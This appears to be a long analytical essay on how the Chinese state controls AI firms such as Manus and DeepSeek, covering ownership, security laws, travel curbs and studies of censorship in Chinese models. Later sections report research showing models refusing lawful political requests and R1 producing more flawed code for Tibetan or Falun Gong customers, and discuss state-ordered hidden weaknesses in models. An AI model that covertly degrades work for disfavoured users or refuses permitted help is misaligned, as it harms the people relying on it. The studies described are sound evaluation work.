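Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reports, citing a person close to Manus, that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other earlier shareholders bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion. If the figure is right, Meta recovered roughly the lowest estimate of what it had paid. Caixin's source didn't name Benchmark, so it's unclear whether the American investor regained its stake. No source shows that Beijing picked the new owners, and it may not have needed to, because a Chinese buyer was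 the obvious choice after an order against foreign investment.

On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations and that its founding team would "continue to lead the company". Neither this announcement nor Caixin's report on it mentions whether Xiao and Ji may now travel. Later that month the company said it was assembling a team for the Chinese market, which it had left just over a year earlier.

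Most recently, on 8 October, the company announced a funding round of more than $500 million (AsiaOne, 2026, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, which gives the sum in Singapore dollars). *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a reported valuation of $4 billion, double the buyback price Caixin had reported in August. The order therefore cost Manus's Chinese shareholders very little, because they bought the company back for about the price at which they had sold it to Meta, and its value has since doubled on paper.

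Meta can't return everything it got from Manus. It had Manus's staff in its offices and put Manus's technology into some of its own products, and its engineers keep what they learned even if it returns the shares. If Beijing mainly wanted to keep the know-how out of American hands, it acted too late to do so completely, though it did stop Meta from keeping the team.

### When the order reached users

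Customers might not have noticed the dispute until 11 August, when Manus published *A Note to Our Users* (2026). The company announced that it would delete data that "certain users" had generated on or after 29 December 2025, the day of Meta's purchase. Affected users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to back up their data. They would then lose access for two days, and from 25 August they could upload the backup and resume work. Other users could keep working throughout.

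The deletion was permanent for anyone who didn't make a backup. Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) warned that the service would be unavailable for "affected regions and users" in the meantime. Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* reported that the deleted material could include account details, subscription records, finished work and the authorisations that let Manus into other services. Without an authorisation, an agent that sorted a recruiter's incoming CVs might no longer be able to open the mailbox. A recruiter who had signed up with a Facebook account and was on holiday for those two weeks could easily have missed the warning, because Manus had no email address for such users and could notify them only in the app.

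China appears to have required the deletion, but this isn't certain. The company attributed it to the separation from Meta and to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", without ever naming China. ASCII.jp's *AIエージェント「Manus」、Meta買収から8ヵ月で再独立へ 一部ユーザーデータ削除も* noted that the company didn't disclose which regions or users it meant. Chambers treats the deletion as part of restoring the situation before the purchase, and the cut-off date supports this.

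Privacy law explains the details at least as well. An order to restore the earlier situation would presumably apply to every user, but Manus deleted only some users' data. It also invited those users to bring the same data straight back, which makes little sense if the aim was to keep the data away from someone. The law in certain places may have prevented Meta's subsidiary from passing personal data to a company with new, largely Chinese owners, but allowed users to hand it over themselves. This explanation is a guess, but neither the separation nor the deletion would have happened without Beijing's order, and the customers who lost two days of service had no say in it.

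### In charge all along, or a veto over ownership

The table shows what each party could do to the agent while Meta owned it and what the Chinese state is known to have done.

| Power | Butterfly Effect | Meta, as owner | Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Wrote the standing instructions | Could direct the company to rewrite them | No known use |
| Observe | Could see tasks and files | Could ask its subsidiary for data | No known access |
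| Stop | Could stop any task or the whole service; suspended some accounts for two days | Could order a shutdown | Never stopped the service; its order led indirectly to the two-day suspension |
| Change | Kept developing the harness | Could direct changes | No known use |
| Replace | Chose the models | Told its own staff to stop using Manus | No known use |
| Compel | Little power over others | Could give orders to the company | Restricted two founders' movements; forced the sale |

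One could read the affair as proof that the Chinese state was in charge of Manus all along. Butterfly Effect had done nearly everything a company can do to leave China. It refused government money, dismissed most of its Chinese staff, blocked Chinese users and sold itself to Meta, yet an office in Beijing still reversed the sale with a single sentence. On this reading, the independence Manus seemed to have in 2025 may have lasted only because nobody in Beijing had objected yet.

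Much happened that Beijing evidently didn't want, which counts against this reading. The founders moved the company abroad without permission, and the sale closed before any ministry commented publicly. Meta then had access to the staff and the technology for about four months before the order came. A government that was in charge of Manus would have stopped the move in July 2025, when it could have done so with little difficulty. Throughout the dispute, Manus kept running on American models and an American cloud and doing tasks for foreign customers. No published account shows an official telling the company what the agent should refuse, asking for a user's files or delaying a release.

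The United States also forced a change of ownership when it made ByteDance give up control of TikTok's US business. ByteDance's stake in the resulting joint venture fell below 20%. Few people would conclude from this that the US government had been deciding what TikTok showed its users. In both cases a state determined who could own a product, but no one has shown that the state operated it. Unlike China's office, Congress and the courts explained their reasons at length.

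The evidence favours the narrower reading, that Beijing held a veto over ownership, but I would not conclude that this was its only power.

Officials who can veto a deal by keeping Xiao and Ji in China could use the same power to ask them for a customer's files, and the request might never become public. The lack of any known request is therefore weaker evidence that none has been made than it would be in a country where companies can openly challenge such requests.

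Beijing's position is also stronger now than before the sale. In December 2025, it would have had to demand data from a company with an American owner, which had its own lawyers and a strong interest in refusing. Today the demand would go to a company whose leading shareholders include Tencent and whose founders have been through the events of March. The company is also hiring for a Chinese version, which it can't launch without the government's goodwill. The servers may still be in the United States and Singapore, but the people with access to them have much more to lose by refusing.

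## DeepSeek and what the Chinese state can require of a small AI company

Unlike Butterfly Effect, which left China and rented most of its models, DeepSeek stayed in Hangzhou, trains its own models and publishes their weights. The Chinese authorities can reach its founder, researchers and servers without dealing with another country. DeepSeek is better known for its models and chatbot than for agents, but other companies can build agents on its models. A government that controlled DeepSeek's training could therefore influence those agents too.

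### Who owns DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with two university classmates, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). In early 2025, press reports estimated that it had fewer than 200 staff. The Information reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had never taken outside money, partly because it didn't want investors pushing it to sell products too quickly.

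DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, after losing several researchers to richer rivals. Luo Fuli had left to lead Xiaomi's AI division, Guo Daya had gone to ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan had gone to Tencent. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* argues that Liang mainly wanted a formal valuation so that he could offer the remaining staff share options with a known price. The round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang.

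He had already secured his control. In April he raised his direct holding from 1% to 34%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc*, and a partnership he controls held the rest. The Information reported that the outside investors then had to invest through another partnership he manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. It said the only exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly, has voting rights and isn't bound by the ban. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays this account and says Reuters couldn't verify it. Techmeme's *China's National AI Industry Investment Fund gained voting rights in DeepSeek* summarises a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources also said that only the state fund got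 votes.

The fund can't outvote Liang, unless it has special rights that nobody has disclosed. ciw.news puts its contribution at roughly 1 billion yuan, which would buy a quarter of one per cent of the company at the valuation of about 400 billion yuan that the South China Morning Post reported. ciw.news also writes that Beijing got "the only outside seat", but its own account of the deal mentions voting rights and not a seat on the board. The fund may care more about information than about its vote, because shareholders in a Chinese company can inspect its accounts and the minutes of shareholders' meetings.

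DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second round in late 2026, including more state money. The new investors included the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that the state supplied more than a fifth of the money, but that most outside investors still have no vote. Some state investors stayed out because they wouldn't enter the partnership structure, and DeepSeek left almost no room to negotiate. If ministries were running DeepSeek, it would probably have found a way to let them in.

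Liang kept control of DeepSeek in 2026, though his stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to merge a company or change its articles, so he can still do either alone.

### The duty to help intelligence agencies

Foreign governments usually point first to Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). It requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "any relevant department, organization or citizen to give necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to the English summary on China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020).

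These agencies are the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence. A People's Liberation Army intelligence officer could therefore, in principle, use Article 14 on DeepSeek. Under Article 16, officers with the required papers may enter restricted premises, question people and examine or obtain files. Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

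On the broad reading, DeepSeek must do whatever an intelligence agency asks, including handing over a user's chats or training a hidden weakness into a model. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, saw signs that the drafters wanted to shift people's duties from helping defend against foreign spies towards helping China's own intelligence work. The law's text gives the broad reading a good deal of support, because it doesn't exclude any kind of help, covers work abroad as well as at home, and doesn't require a court's approval. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist its intelligence efforts.

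The narrow reading starts from the phrase "in accordance with the law". Article 7 belongs to the general provisions, which in Chinese statutes usually state principles, so an agency would need a more specific rule behind each request. Article 14 covers only "necessary" help. Article 8 requires respect for the rights of individuals and organisations, Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets and personal information, and Article 27 lets anyone report abuses. The penalty is for obstructing officers, and a company that declines an open-ended request isn't obviously obstructing them. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued similarly to American regulators in 2018 that Chinese law gave no agency the power to order backdoors in the company's equipment.

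The narrow reading probably fits the law's wording better. But it would protect a company only if an independent body enforced it, and under Article 27 complaints go to "relevant authorities" that answer to the same Party leadership as the agencies. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice, which suggests the agencies were already getting such help before 2017.

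Even the narrow reading gives DeepSeek little protection if an agency wants data the company has stored, because other laws specifically cover such requests. The choice of reading matters more for an order to sabotage a model that foreigners use. No specific rule obviously requires the company to obey such an order, so under the narrow reading a manager who wanted to refuse would at least have a legal argument.

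No agency is known to have used either article on an AI company. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since Article 7 would forbid the company to talk about it.

### Rules on data and content

Under the privacy policy it published in early 2025, DeepSeek keeps its users' data, including that of users abroad, on servers in China. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies to all of it. Article 35 lets the police and state security agencies obtain data they need to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", and organisations and individuals must cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and the managers responsible can face smaller fines.

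Article 36 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. If a German user asked DeepSeek's chatbot about a tax problem, Article 35 would require DeepSeek to give the chat to the Chinese police if they made a valid request, but DeepSeek would need official approval before giving it to the German police. There is no public case of Article 35 being used against an AI company, although an ordinary request wouldn't leave a public record.

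The main rules on the answers a model gives are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public in China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that, for example, incites subversion of state power. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. When it discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training or similar steps, and report the matter. Inspectors can ask it to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Regulators can suspend a service that doesn't comply.

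Unlike the intelligence law, these rules are used routinely and visibly, and the CAC publishes lists of services that have filed. They give the state a standing way to have models changed without an officer asking for a particular answer. They don't apply to a company that offers nothing to the public in China. Butterfly Effect stayed outside them by blocking Chinese users, but DeepSeek couldn't do that without giving up its home market.

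### The Party as colleague and shareholder

The state can also influence a company through a Party organisation inside it. The Party's constitution requires one in any workplace with at least three full Party members, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions it needs for its activities. The organisation's powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company such as DeepSeek, the organisation promotes Party policy, oversees compliance with the law and leads the trade union, but it has no formal power to choose the chief executive or approve a model.

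The Party enforces these duties through its own hierarchy. A DeepSeek engineer who is a Party member is also personally subject to Party discipline. This might matter more than the Party organisation's formal role if an official wanted a favour done discreetly. There is no public evidence that a Party organisation has steered DeepSeek's models.

More recently, the state has taken small shareholdings with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's directors. No general law obliges a private AI company to sell such a stake. Companies agree to sell, presumably because refusing would make their regulator harder to deal with, and the state then enforces its rights as a shareholder. ByteDance has since become one of China's largest AI developers. Outsiders don't know what the director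 has asked for or blocked.

Like a golden share, the state fund's stake in DeepSeek is tiny and came with rights that other investors didn't get. But neither DeepSeek nor the fund has published terms that would give the fund a veto or a board seat, so I would not call the stake a golden share yet.

### Passports, investors and chips

Most of the reported pressure on DeepSeek has been on its employees and investors, and nearly all the reports rely on unnamed sources. In March 2025 The Information reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had barred some of its model researchers from travelling abroad freely. The Decoder reported that staff who worked on models had to hand over their passports, but it couldn't establish whether the company or the authorities had ordered this.

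The confusion may be deliberate. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers sometimes presented such arrangements as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. The stated reason was that engineers might see state or commercial secrets. Chinese rules now also protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) finds that this has made the limits even less clear.

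By May 2026, important AI staff at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed approval from the authorities before going abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials decided who needed approval based on their importance to the country, not just their rank. Neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to Bloomberg.

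In September the agency reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays the report in Ukrainian, adds that two sources said officials had already informed several specialists. It isn't clear whether any of them work at DeepSeek. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, describes a possible legal basis, though this detail is unconfirmed. It is a State Council rule, in force since 15 September, that lets the authorities restrict travel by people who might endanger the security of China's industry or technology.

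If these reports are accurate, some of DeepSeek's staff face a milder version of what Manus's founders faced from March. A researcher whose children need a permit for their summer holiday has a reason to help an official who calls, even if the official never mentions the holiday or the intelligence law.

In March 2025, two other people told The Information that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is headquartered, was already vetting potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. Officials therefore had some influence over who could own DeepSeek more than a year before it sold a stake. The screening may be one reason the largest outside investors are all Chinese.

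There is less evidence of pressure over chips. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Donald Trump has claimed that Beijing broadly refuses to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump wasn't talking specifically about DeepSeek, and American limits on chip sales had already given the company a good commercial reason to prepare to do without Nvidia. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is therefore consistent with official pressure but doesn't prove it.

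### Police data on an American company's servers

In September 2026 the CAC opened an investigation into DeepSeek, the most direct use of state power against the company in any of these reports. It began with a 154-page report that Anthropic published on 10 September. The report alleged that seven Chinese AI companies had secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and collected its answers as training data, and that DeepSeek had relayed more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July.

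Some of these requests came from engineers working on a case-management system for a city's police. They included data for comparing a person's movements with police records and national identification numbers, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. The engineers presumably thought a Chinese model was answering them.

Twelve days after the report, the CAC summoned all seven companies. It then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, according to unnamed sources cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that the regulator sent officials to both companies' offices to interview executives and staff. The regulator feared that sensitive military, police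 and corporate information had reached the United States, which could breach China's data security laws. The 2023 measures also forbid AI services from unlawfully passing on users' inputs.

Alibaba's alleged traffic was more than ten times as large as DeepSeek's. Bai (2026), in *La Cina indaga su DeepSeek e Moonshot*, reports that the CAC picked DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the detailed examples in Anthropic's report, not the volume of traffic. As of 24 September, the CAC hadn't decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

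Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and was accusing it of copying its work, so its account deserves some caution. If the account is roughly right, officials seem to have learned from an American company's public report that Chinese police data was leaving the country. They had the legal power to inspect DeepSeek's records all along, but either they hadn't used it or they had looked in the wrong place. Once they had a reason to act, they took about two weeks to enter the company's offices. The Chinese state could evidently compel DeepSeek much more easily than it could observe it. During those 14 days in July, Anthropic could read police engineers' requests, and the CAC apparently didn't know those requests had left DeepSeek.

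### How open weights limit everyone's control

Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a hospital in Canada could put V4 on its own servers and build an agent that sorts letters from family doctors by urgency. DeepSeek could not see the letters or switch the agent off, which is true of the maker of any open-weight model. The hospital could also retrain the model. The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, less than a month after R1's release, to remove its refusals on topics politically sensitive in China.

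None of the Chinese laws above gives the state much power over the hospital's copy. The police can demand DeepSeek's records, but DeepSeek has none about the hospital. The CAC can order the company to take the weights off the internet, and officials could take away Liang's passport, but neither he nor the company can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Inside China, open weights can reduce DeepSeek's power without reducing the state's. Shanghai Daily's *With telecom carriers on board, DeepSeek emerges as national AI powerhouse* reports that in February 2025 the three big state-owned telecoms carriers all integrated DeepSeek's model into their services, including their clouds. When a customer uses a copy run by China Mobile, whose controlling shareholder is the state, China Mobile holds the logs. DeepSeek doesn't have that data, so it can't refuse to share it. An official can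 go to the carrier, which has less reason than a private company to resist.

| Power | DeepSeek's own service | Copy on a Chinese state-owned carrier's cloud | Copy on a foreign user's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | User and DeepSeek, within China's content rules | Customer and carrier, within the same rules if the service is public | User |
| Observe | DeepSeek; any company to which it relays requests | Carrier | User |
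| Stop | DeepSeek | Carrier | User |
| Change | DeepSeek | Carrier; DeepSeek only by offering new versions | User; DeepSeek only by offering new versions |
| Replace | User, by leaving | Carrier (model); customer (whole service) | User |
| Compel | Chinese state, over DeepSeek | Chinese state, over the carrier | The user's own government |

DeepSeek keeps some influence over the foreign copies through the way it trained the model, and users who want a better DeepSeek model must wait for the company to publish one. The Chinese state therefore has the most influence over these copies before a release, when it can still ask for changes to the model or stop its publication.

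Beijing may be about to use this influence. In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Liang has told investors that he plans to keep building open models. If Beijing overruled him, the Canadian hospital's agent would continue sorting letters with V4, but the hospital would have to find its next model elsewhere.

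## Tests of whether Chinese models follow the Party's line

Every downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model carries any political loyalty that DeepSeek trained into it, but Cowen didn't think such loyalty was very deep. In his March 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that Chinese systems look aligned with the Party because of "some crude, ex post censorship and loyalty training". But he argued that the information they had learned from gives things very different weights than the Party does in its decisions. He doubted that a model with the Party's narrow view could be a leading product, since competition probably favours models with broad knowledge over dogmatic ones.

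He went further in Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?*, an April 2025 post that excerpts his column for The Free Press. He wrote that leading models reflect Western notions of rationality and objectivity because they learned mostly from Western text. He included DeepSeek, which he thought was very likely trained on the output of OpenAI's models. He argued that DeepSeek "still thinks like an American" unless a question is framed in terms hostile to the Party. He concluded that these models would nudge everyone who relies on them, including the Party, in a Western direction.

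Cowen was therefore claiming that the loyalty was added late and that the rest of the model is Western, and either claim could be true without the other.

### Where political content gets in

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, along with the text's slant and gaps. For example, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) points out that decades of censorship have left Chinese text with little about protests.

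In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers or rewards it for answers that people prefer. A company can use this stage to teach a model to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or to answer them with the official position. Whoever hosts the finished model can also add filters, which are separate software that checks questions and answers and can block or replace them without changing the model's weights.

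China's content rules affect AI companies' data sources as well as their filters. Pan and Xu quote the internet regulator's account of a campaign from April to July 2025, in which the AI company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and others, such as 360, got better at blocking sensitive content.

With an open-weight model, testers can ask the same question in the company's app and on a downloaded copy running on their own hardware. If the app blocks an answer that the copy gives, a filter is the cause. If the copy refuses too, the cause is in the weights. This comparison can't show which stage of training led to the refusal. To find out, researchers have to examine the model as it was before post-training, or train a model on chosen text and see what changes.

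### What remains in a copy of R1

People using DeepSeek's app in early 2025 could watch its R1 model reason through a sensitive question, then see the text replaced by a refusal. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that running the model locally avoided most of this, but that some censorship and bias remained.

*R1dacted* (2025) tested a local copy of R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On some questions about China, the copy skipped the reasoning and gave either a flat refusal or a stock answer that was positive about China. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found similar behaviour in a smaller version of R1 and checked whether the missing reasoning was causing the refusals. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, so the topic evidently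 mattered much more than the missing reasoning.

The smaller versions of R1 also help show which stage of training introduced the censorship. DeepSeek made them by training existing models, such as Meta's Llama, on answers from the full R1. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, found that a Llama-based version's political biases were often more extreme than R1's. Meta, not DeepSeek, had pretrained Llama, so this version presumably picked up most of these biases from R1's answers. This is good evidence for Cowen's "ex post", because it means later training is enough to install the censorship.

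Perplexity's modified R1 suggests that later training can also remove much of the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes another group that edited or removed the weights most associated with censorship. The group reported that the model then answered political questions without refusing and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. The paper describes R1's censorship as a substantial but partly editable part of what the model learned, with the app's filters on top.

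### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan's 2023 model about 60%. The American models, versions of GPT and Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

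The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If censored training text were the main cause, they should have refused far more often in Chinese. They refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against the idea that they were simply less capable. Pan and Xu think companies are deliberately restricting answers to satisfy the government, though they stress that their comparison can't prove it. They reached the models through programming interfaces, where a company's filters could have added to the refusals, and three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023.

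Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of English requests the models refused.

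| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

In one case, Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. It refused to do the same for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. The American models also gave more cautious answers about China, so Chinese regulation probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

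The Chinese models also refused more requests that would help to mobilise others (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%). This was true even when the activity supported the government, where refusals rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. Liu and colleagues compare this with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left criticism online but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

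The pattern in what these models refuse is close to the one researchers had already found in the state's own censorship, so "crude" describes how they refuse better than what they refuse. They turned down 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them as non-mobilising about 95% of the time. The developers may have preferred models that refuse too much because models that refuse too little could get them into trouble. Refusing too much is a disadvantage for the Party, which learns about local failures partly from the criticism it tolerates.

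Counting refusals misses some of the censorship. In Liu and colleagues' preliminary Chinese-language results, 23% of the answers deflected the request, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek by researchers at the University of Southern California, found the same kind of problem. According to ChinaFile, R1 failed to answer fewer than 2% of more than 600 sensitive questions, but over 11% of its answers didn't match the question or its own reasoning. It sometimes reasoned through facts that it then left out of the answer or replaced with official language.

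In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found refusals or omissions in the Western and Russian models as well as the Chinese ones, mostly tailored to the audience in the provider's own country.

### The American government's figures

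CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the best-known official test in September 2025. It found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese. By those figures, V3.1 usually didn't repeat the Party's claims in either language, despite the fourfold difference between the DeepSeek and US models.

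Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish company and a Chinese ministry could download the same weights and get noticeably different answers because they ask in different languages.

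CAISI isn't neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said its DeepSeek evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" showed that "American AI dominates". Its choice of questions and headlines therefore calls for caution. Its basic finding that Chinese models censor more is still credible, because academic researchers who used different questions found the same.

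### Is the rest of the model Western?

Cowen's claim about training data is harder to test because companies rarely publish that data. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this material.

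To see what such text does, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 on more of it. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Nine annotators also compared answers from American companies' commercial models without knowing which language they came from, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. State media may not explain all of this, because ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favourable to China than English writing is. But a Chinese official who consults even an American model will probably do so in Chinese, where the Party's influence on the training data is strongest.

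The evidence on broader values is mixed. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire on national culture. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 gave answers close to those of Americans and far from those of Chinese people, even when the researchers asked in Chinese or told the model to answer as a Chinese person would. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models' answers to moral questions and the World Values Survey with people's answers, and concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models.

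*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also found that DeepSeek resembled American models in its attitude to hierarchy, but Alibaba's Qwen matched Chinese values on every dimension. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek put less weight on power and achievement than ChatGPT and Gemini did. The paper links this to the collectivism of Chinese text. The language of the question also affects the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 took a China-oriented view when asked in Chinese which country would win the AI race.

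These questionnaires are a weak test of what Cowen meant. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* found that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored closer to China than to the United States when asked in English, which is a reason not to read much into such scores. More importantly, the questionnaires measure things like ordinary people's deference to authority and attitudes to leisure. The Party's priorities differ from the average Chinese person's, and a model could share American views on leisure while valuing political stability as highly as the Politburo does.

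Tests on political questions give a clearer result. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite side. This doesn't contradict Cowen, who made an exception for Chinese politics, but that exception could cover much of what a Party official would want advice about.

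Cowen was largely right that the models' loyalty to the Party is a late addition. His claim about a Western core is plausible for DeepSeek, and more so if Anthropic is right that the company trained on Claude's answers, but it looks doubtful for Qwen. His argument from competition is the weakest part. ChinaFile found that many Western users knew about the censorship and didn't care, because they wanted help with coding or customer service. Dogma drives customers away only when it makes a product worse at what they want, and a refusal to discuss Tiananmen rarely does that.

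### From answers to actions

A model that won't discuss Tiananmen isn't necessarily working for the Party. An agent would be working for the Party if, for example, it copied a customer's files to Chinese officials or quietly dropped a government critic from a shortlist of job candidates. Only a few experiments have tested for anything close to this behavior.

CrowdStrike's test is the most suggestive. The company ran the full R1 weights itself, so DeepSeek's filters did not affect the results, and gave the model 50 coding tasks. It then added irrelevant details about the customer, in 121 combinations, and ran each one five times. Without these details, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused to write code for Falun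 Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. It often drew up a detailed plan before refusing at the last moment.

The rise for Tibet amounts to only about 20 more flawed programs out of 250, and CrowdStrike presumably picked a striking example. A language model graded the code, although it agreed with a human 91% of the time on a sample of 85. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. But it reports significantly less secure code for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, which makes a fluke less likely.

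CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught R1 to sabotage anyone. It guesses that political training led the model to associate these names with something bad, and that this made its code worse. CrowdStrike also tested code for the Islamic State, but its article doesn't give the result, which would help to separate the effect of political training from a general reluctance to help suspicious groups. Whatever the cause, a Tibetan bank would get worse software without being told. Any hacker could exploit the flaws, so they wouldn't serve Beijing in particular.

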